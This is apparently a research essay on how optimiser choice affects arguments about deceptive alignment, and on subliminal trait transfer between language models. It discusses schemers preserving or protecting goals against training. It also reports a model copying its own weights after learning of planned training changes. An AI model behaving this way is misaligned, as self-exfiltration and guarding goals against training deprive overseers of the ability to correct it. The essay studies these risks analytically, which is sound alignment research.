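With random batches, an adaptive optimizer can keep strengthening a proxy that raises the average loss. Suppose increasing a weight strengthens a proxy that helps slightly in most batches but does serious harm in a few. The weight's gradient is $-1$ in 90% of batches and $+10$ in the other 10%. The mean gradient is $+0.1$, so SGD reduces the weight on average, which lowers the loss. Sign descent increases the weight in nine batches out of ten. RMSProp with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ also reduces the weight on average, because one batch hardly affects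 its denominator. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, each rare large gradient increases its own denominator enough that the weight slowly increases on average.

The path arguments also need something stronger than a falling loss. They compare routes by how steep they are, and steepness depends on the optimiser. Suppose that turning a proxy into a long-term goal means changing one weight with a gradient of 1, while improving a pointer means changing 100 other weights with gradients of 0.05 each. The loss falls at a rate proportional to the following amounts:

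| Optimiser | From the long-term goal | From the pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $1^2 = 1$ | $100 \times 0.05^2 = 0.25$ |
| Sign descent | $1$ | $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ |

Gradient descent gets most of its improvement from the long-term goal, while sign descent gets most from the pointer. Adam with little noise would resemble sign descent here. Compared with gradient descent, it favours changes spread across many weights.

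The assignment of weights in this example is invented, so it doesn't show that Adam makes deception less likely. Hubinger calls the switch to a long-term goal a short and simple modification, but a change that is simple to describe might involve millions of weights. Carlsmith suspects that goals in real networks will be messy, made up of many overlapping heuristics and habits of attention. Until someone can measure how such changes are spread across the weights, the claim that one route is steepest has no clear meaning for Adam.

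### Diminishing returns and the order of learning

The premise about order depends heavily on diminishing returns. If a proxy fails less and less often, gradient descent should improve it more and more slowly, which gives the model time to learn about the training process first.

Suppose the proxy fails on a fraction $p$ of examples, and the gradient for some weight is 1 on those examples and 0 on all others. The average gradient is $p$, so SGD corrects the weight at a speed proportional to $p$. With a batch of $B$ examples, the gradient's variance is $p(1-p)/B$. Dividing the mean by the root of the mean square gives Adam's approximate average speed, as a fraction of the learning rate:

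$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + p(1-p)/B}} = \sqrt{\frac{Bp}{Bp + 1 - p}}$$

The speeds relative to a proxy that always fails are:

| Proxy fails on | SGD | Adam, batch of 1 | Adam, batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of examples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.996 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

Xu's figure of a 99% smaller benefit therefore means 99% slower correction under SGD but only about 5% slower correction under Adam with the large batch. Under Adam, the rarity of failures has little effect on the speed of correction once a typical batch contains several of them.

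This is the most favourable case for Adam, because the weight is used for nothing else. If unrelated examples add noise to its gradient with a standard deviation of 1 per example, the speed in the 1% case with the large batch falls from 0.95 to about 0.3, which is still far above SGD's 0.01.

Adam could therefore perfect a network's proxies earlier than Hubinger's argument suggests. In Vasudeva and colleagues' Boolean task, Adam largely dropped a misleading input that SGD kept, which is a difference in this direction. But the same calculation applies to learning rare facts about the world, including facts about how training works. Adam speeds up both kinds of learning, and the premise does not determine by how much for each. The order of learning under gradient flow is a poor guide to which finishes first under Adam.

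Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but cited evidence for both possibilities. His evidence for high path dependence included the finding that copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised in very different ways. The degree of path dependence may also differ between optimisers. In Gronich and Vardi's theorems on deep networks trained at a constant learning rate, early gradients permanently affect which solution Adam reaches.

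### Which kind of simplicity

The experiments on simplicity bias test whether a network relies on the easiest feature of its inputs. Hubinger uses "simplicity" to mean how short the code for the network's algorithm would be, while Carlsmith mostly uses it to mean how few parameters encode that algorithm. Adam's weaker bias toward easy features is therefore not direct evidence that it would be biased toward complicated goals.

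Carlsmith's main reason for expecting a preference for fewer parameters is that the network can use the freed parameters to earn more reward. This pressure comes from the loss, so it should exist under any optimiser that lowers the loss. But it is strong only if parameters are scarce. If a network has more parameters than it needs, two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training can have the same loss, and which one the network learns depends on the optimiser's implicit bias.

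The earlier one-example problem, with inputs of 3 and 1, shows how the choice could differ. Suppose the two inputs are concepts that a network already represents, and training must learn how strongly each should influence the system's actions. If the weights start at zero, the weaker concept, with input 1, ends up with 10% of the total influence under gradient descent and 25% under sign descent.

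If goals form in a similar way, Adam would be more likely than gradient descent to produce a system that acts on a mixture of goals. Hubinger's argument assumes a single goal, and he accepts that real systems will probably be messier.

### Goals that hardly affect the loss

Hubinger's claim that a deceptive system's goal crystallises is the premise most exposed to a change of optimiser. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has a steady gradient of 0.000001. Gradient descent moves the second weight a millionth as far as the first. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam's steps, as fractions of the learning rate, are

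$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-8}} \approx 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + 10^{-8}} \approx 0.99$$

The two weights move almost equally far. The step falls to half the learning rate when the gradient equals $\epsilon$, and to about 1% of the learning rate when the gradient is $10^{-10}$. A weight stops moving only when its gradient is exactly zero and the momentum from earlier gradients has decayed.

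Such a small gradient will often be mostly noise. If the noise averages zero and varies independently from batch to batch, Adam moves the weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.1 over a million steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Because Adam divides by the size of the noise, that size does not matter as long as it is well above $\epsilon$. With noise of size $10^{-6}$ and a learning rate of 0.1, SGD would move the same weight by only about 0.0001 over the same number of steps.

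This strengthens an objection that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. If a schemer's performance does not depend on what its goal is, the goal could "float around" from one scheming goal to another during training. A system that expects this has less reason to scheme, since good performance would not preserve its goal. Adam could cause this drift by changing weights that SGD would leave almost untouched. But a change in one weight need not change the goal, and if the goal began to affect performance again, the gradient would start to counteract the drift.

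Weight decay can erode a crystallised goal under either optimiser. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and $\lambda = 0.1$, AdamW shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000 at each step. A weight that receives no gradient for a million steps loses more than 99.99% of its original value. SGD with the same shrinkage per step erases it just as fast. Hubinger presumably had this in mind when he made an exception for regularisation, but over a long run the effect could be large enough that his rule no longer holds.

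Although Adam is worse than SGD at preserving parts of a network with no consistent effect on the loss, it is better at preserving parts that reduce the loss slightly but consistently. Suppose a steady gradient of size $10^{-6}$ pushes a weight upward while decay pulls it toward zero. Under SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.0001$, which gives the same shrinkage per step as AdamW, the two balance when the weight is $10^{-6}/0.0001 = 0.01$. Under AdamW they balance at $0.99/0.1 = 9.9$. A goal that helped performance by a tiny but consistent amount could therefore survive under AdamW and largely vanish under SGD.

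A system might also try to protect its goal. Carlsmith cites an example from Xu in which many other computations use a number that depends on the goal, so any change to the goal damages performance. The gradient would then oppose such changes, and Adam would respond to it as SGD does. Carlsmith thinks protecting a goal this way would be very difficult for any system not far beyond human ability.

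### Data and reward may matter more

These effects could be small compared with those of the training data and the reward. Hubinger points out that developers can fix the coin problem by moving the coin. When the coin is always at the right edge, heading right earns as much reward as seeking the coin, so the optimiser's bias can determine which one the network learns. Once the coin appears elsewhere, heading right earns less, which gives any competent optimiser a training signal to correct it.

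Training data also strongly affects larger systems. Carlsmith discusses experiments with Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model tried to copy its own weights far more often after fine-tuning on documents that described a planned change to its training than after fine-tuning on unrelated documents.

Hubinger's estimates also vary with the type of training. In the discussion of his talk, he put the chance of deceptively aligned models at about 80% if reinforcement learning in complex environments is the first path to transformative AI, and at about 30% if language modelling is. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously, but the gap suggests that he expects the task and the reward to matter a great deal. Carlsmith's proposals for reducing the risk, such as training on shorter tasks and searching for bad proxies before a system understands its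 situation, also change the training tasks rather than the optimiser.

I find this reply convincing for proxies that fail somewhere in training, because the data then provide a gradient against them. It is less convincing for a schemer that already behaves perfectly in training. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the schemer from a well-intentioned system, so the optimiser's bias and the order in which training built the system's goals could still matter.

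Researchers could use the coin game to compare the two influences. They could move the coin away from the edge in, say, 0%, 1% and 10% of training levels, and train networks with SGD, Adam and Muon at each share. They would need to tune each optimiser, use many random seeds and compare networks that earn equal reward in training. If moving the coin in 1% of levels changes where the networks go far more than switching optimisers does, the data matter more than the optimiser in that game. Researchers could also measure how many altered levels each optimiser needs before its networks reliably go to the coin. The calculation about rare failures predicts that Adam will need fewer updates than SGD, and that its advantage will grow with the batch size.

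For crystallised goals, researchers could instead give a network a harmless trait that has no effect on its loss in later training, then continue training copies of it with SGD, Adam and AdamW. They could ignore the optimiser when arguing about crystallised goals if the trait lasted equally long in all the copies, but not if it faded much faster under Adam even without weight decay.

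## Learned traits: a one-step theorem and experiments on optimiser choice

The arguments about deceptive alignment rest on informal reasoning about what SGD tends to find, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) proves a theorem about how traits pass between models. The theorem assumes plain gradient steps and a student model that starts from the same weights as the teacher it learns to imitate. If the teacher acquires a trait through a small gradient step, a small step of imitation moves the student toward that trait too, even when the student imitates the teacher only on unrelated inputs.

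In their best-known experiment, a teacher language model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything else. A student fine-tuned on the numbers then began to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect was most reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, point out that OpenAI does not disclose how this service trains models, so the optimiser in those experiments is unknown.

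### The theorem for plain gradient steps

Let $L_T$ be the loss that teaches the trait and $g$ its gradient at the shared starting weights. The teacher takes the step $\Delta_T = -\eta_T\, g$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the network's outputs on the unrelated inputs with respect to the weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs on those inputs change by $J\Delta_T$.

The student is still at the starting weights. It minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, and the gradient of this imitation loss is $-J^\top J \Delta_T$. Writing $M = J^\top J$, the student's step is

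$$\Delta_S = \eta_S\, M \Delta_T = -\eta_S\eta_T\, M g$$

At the student's new weights, the teacher's loss has therefore changed by

$$g \cdot \Delta_S = -\eta_S\eta_T\; g^\top M g = -\eta_S\eta_T\, \|Jg\|^2$$

This is never positive, and it is zero only if the teacher's step left its outputs on the unrelated inputs unchanged to first order. If the student instead imitates the teacher's probabilities with cross-entropy, the covariance matrix of the predicted distribution appears between $J^\top$ and $J$. That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the conclusion is the same. The shared starting point is essential, because two models with different weights would have different Jacobians and the product would no longer be a square.

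### The theorem with preconditioners

The following extension to optimisers such as Adam is an original derivation and does not come from Cloud and colleagues. Give the teacher a preconditioner $P_T$ and the student a preconditioner $P_S$, both diagonal with positive entries. The steps become $\Delta_T = -\eta_T P_T\, g$ and $\Delta_S = \eta_S P_S M \Delta_T$, and the teacher's loss changes by

$$-\eta_S\eta_T\; g^\top P_S\, M\, P_T\, g$$

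If the preconditioners are equal, this is $-\eta_S\eta_T\,\|JPg\|^2$ and the guarantee survives. If they differ, the change can be positive. Suppose there are two weights and one output, $w_1 - w_2$, so that $M = aa^\top$ with $a = (1, -1)$. Let $g = (1, 1)$, $P_S = \operatorname{diag}(1, 0.1)$ and $P_T = \operatorname{diag}(0.1, 1)$. Then

$$g^\top P_S M P_T g = (a \cdot P_S g)(a \cdot P_T g) = 0.9 \times (-0.9) = -0.81$$

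and the teacher's loss rises by $0.81\,\eta_S\eta_T$. The teacher improved mainly by lowering $w_2$, which raised the output. The student matches the higher output mainly by raising $w_1$, and raising $w_1$ makes the teacher's loss worse. With plain gradient steps for both models, the change in this example would be exactly zero.

Training both models with Adam at the same settings does not restore the guarantee. Adam computes each model's preconditioner from that model's own gradients, and the student is trained on a different loss from the teacher. The guarantee can fail on Adam's first step, which is sign descent. Suppose the teacher's loss has gradient $g = (3, 1)$ and the output is $w_1 - 2w_2$. The teacher lowers both weights equally, which raises the output. To match it, the student raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ equally. This raises the teacher's loss by $3 - 1 = 2$ times the student's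 learning rate, whereas plain gradient steps would have lowered it.

Even without the guarantee, the diagonal entries of $M$ always contribute a reduction in the teacher's loss, whatever the two preconditioners are, and only the off-diagonal entries can outweigh them. Suppose a network has very many weights and the entries of $g$ and $J$ are independent, normally distributed random numbers. If the student imitates one output, a first step of sign descent by each model raises the teacher's loss in about 28% of cases. With ten outputs, the share falls to about 1%. Real gradients are not random numbers, but imitation usually involves far more than ten outputs, so transfer could easily remain the normal result under Adam.

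### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues also tested the effect in a small image classifier, which is closer to the theorem's assumptions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and describe its set-up in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that the teacher's training ignores. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits. A student with the same initial weights then learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels.

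*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original students classified more than 50% of real test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The original paper also reported that the effect did not depend on the choice of optimiser and appeared after a single step of SGD. Blank and colleagues also obtained the effect with plain SGD.

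The theorem covers only one step, but similar reasoning seems to explain longer training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed the digit experiment across 100 random seeds. The gradient of the imitation loss kept a small positive alignment with the gradient for classifying digits. When the researchers removed the aligned part from each update, the student learned much less about digits, although its imitation loss on the extra outputs was nearly the same.

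Shared starting weights also matter over many steps. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) gradually varied the initialisation and found that the student's accuracy correlated at 0.98 with how similar its internal representations were to the teacher's.

### Whether language models need Adam for the effect

Researchers disagree about whether the effect in language models depends on the optimiser. All the main comparisons used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank update $BA$ to each weight matrix, where $A$ and $B$ are small trainable matrices. The trait was usually a preference for cats.

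| Study | Student's training data | Result | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | 10,000 examples | Adam transferred the preference, SGD did not | Similar final training loss |
| Nief and colleagues | 10,000 examples | SGD, Muon and AdamW transferred it about equally | Training losses were similar |
| Feng and colleagues | 10,000 examples, repeated 30 times | AdamW transferred it, SGD did not | 4,500 steps |
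| Feng and colleagues | 100,000 different examples | SGD transferred it | 4,500 steps |

In Blank and colleagues' standard set-up with AdamW, students named the cat in an average of 67.7% of answers over six runs, up from 2.0% before training. Plain SGD failed to produce this effect at the same learning rate, but its training loss was also very different. It failed again after the researchers adjusted its learning rate to make the losses similar.

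They trace the failure to a small share of the LoRA parameters whose gradients are so large that they dominate SGD's updates. The gradient also has a weak but consistent component in the direction of the trait, which the large gradients outweigh. They froze the tenth of the parameters with the largest gradients, those to which Adam had given the smallest multipliers, and trained the rest with a single step size. The preference then transferred, so the student did not need a separate step size for each parameter as long as the few largest gradients could not dominate the updates.

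Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the success with SGD in Nief and colleagues' setting. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that SGD mainly needs more varied data, but that does not explain why 10,000 examples were enough for Nief and colleagues. The datasets may be part of the explanation, since Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the numbers affected transfer much more than the training seed.

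Learning-rate tuning is another possible cause. Feng and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 for SGD, 15,000 times the 0.0002 they used for AdamW, and they tried only two SGD learning rates on the repeated data. A researcher who tuned SGD over a range suited to AdamW would probably have found no effect.

The theorem is a poor guide to these results. It covers SGD and not AdamW, yet AdamW transferred the preference in all three studies and SGD did so only in some conditions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives the direction of a small step but no lower limit on its size. The teachers in these comparisons also got their preference from an instruction, not from the gradient step that the theorem assumes. Blank and colleagues did train one teacher, on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats. An AdamW-trained student of that teacher showed a weaker effect, reaching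 19.2% after nine passes through the data.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation similar to the derivation above. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known vector $\Delta_T$ to its internal activations, then measured how well the student recovered it. The student's gradients pointed toward $F\Delta_T$ rather than $\Delta_T$ itself, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, which plays the role of $M$. Gradient descent undoes this distortion over many steps. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, it recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples. When it learned only from tokens the teacher sampled, it fell well short even with tens of thousands of examples. Sampling adds noise that makes the distortion harder to undo, so this account fits the finding that new examples help more than repeated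 ones.

Other training choices changed the outcome at least as much as the optimiser did. With 25,800 examples and tuned learning rates, Feng and colleagues' students named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% after rank-1 LoRA. With 10,000 examples, a penalty on large weights raised the figure for a rank-128 student from 0% to 78%. Feng and colleagues normally chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, but when they chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out number sequences, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

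### SGD and AdamW in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is closer to the training that arguments about learned goals have in mind. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared four optimisers on language models that received rewards for answers a program could check. Their main method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. They trained three models on 35,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The averages, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, were:

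| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2% | 56.8% | 57.7% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.6% | 29.6% | 27.9% | 28.4% |

No optimiser is consistently best, and most of the differences are probably noise. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by about 0.6 points. SGD also performed about as well as AdamW with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and in a longer run of 500 steps on synthetic tasks. In pretraining, by contrast, Adam usually reaches a much lower loss on text than SGD.

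SGD needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW here too. The researchers compared models after equal numbers of steps rather than at equal training reward, though for the smaller Qwen model, SGD's final reward matched or exceeded AdamW's. On programming tasks, SGD's first-attempt accuracy averaged 8.7 points higher than AdamW's. A gap that large could mean that AdamW's learning rate was poorly suited to those tasks.

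Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Adam's rescaling matters less in reinforcement learning because $\sqrt{v}$ varies less between weights. Its standard deviation was about 22 times as large in supervised fine-tuning. But making every gradient 22 times smaller would reduce the standard deviation by the same factor without making Adam's steps any more even. Their measurement of momentum is more persuasive, because it showed that the running average of past gradients in reinforcement learning was almost perpendicular to the current gradient. The average therefore carried little information about which way to move next.

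The optimisers reached similar scores but changed very different shares of the weights. In Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed about 9% of the weights by more than 0.00001, and RMSProp changed about 14%. SGD changed about 0.01%, with or without momentum. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Adam's division enlarges tiny updates that rounding would otherwise erase. This agrees with the earlier calculation about weights with very small gradients.

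A trait that does not affect reward might therefore be more likely to survive reinforcement learning with SGD. But the experiment measured correct answers, not traits. And 0.01% of an eight-billion-parameter model is still about 800,000 weights, enough to noticeably change its mathematical ability and perhaps other behaviour.

### Forgetting and unlearning

Experiments on forgetting measure more directly what survives further training. A model forgets when it loses earlier knowledge while learning new material. The fairest comparison is between models that have learned the new material equally well, because longer fine-tuning also causes more forgetting.

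*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares how much forgetting different optimisers cause at the same fine-tuning loss. The researchers pretrained small language models with AdamW, then fine-tuned copies with different optimisers. Methods based on Muon caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one model and 2.1 times as much in another. SGD caused the least forgetting, but the loss in those runs was clearly higher, so the researchers did not treat them as comparable.

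Muon itself may not be the cause, because the Muon runs changed optimiser between pretraining and fine-tuning and the AdamW runs did not. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining. With one optimiser throughout, Muon balanced learning and forgetting better than AdamW on general instructions, and about equally well on mathematics and code. An optimiser's effect in fine-tuning can therefore depend on which optimiser was used in pretraining. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the comparison also depends on the amount of pretraining data.

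The optimisers used earlier in training affect a model's traits as well as its knowledge. Most of the theory compares optimisers that start from random weights, but developers usually fine-tune a model that is already trained. An experiment that switches from AdamW to SGD only for fine-tuning tests the effect of that last stage, and gives little evidence of what SGD would have produced from the start.

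Unlearning removes knowledge, often dangerous knowledge, from a model, but a little further training often brings it back. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) reports that cruder optimisers make the removal more resistant to tampering with the weights. These include quantised updates, which reduce each entry of the update to a few possible values, and zeroth-order updates, which estimate the gradient from loss values alone. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports more lasting removal with sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights as well as at the current ones. In both cases the optimiser affected how the model responded to later training, which its loss at the end of unlearning would not show.
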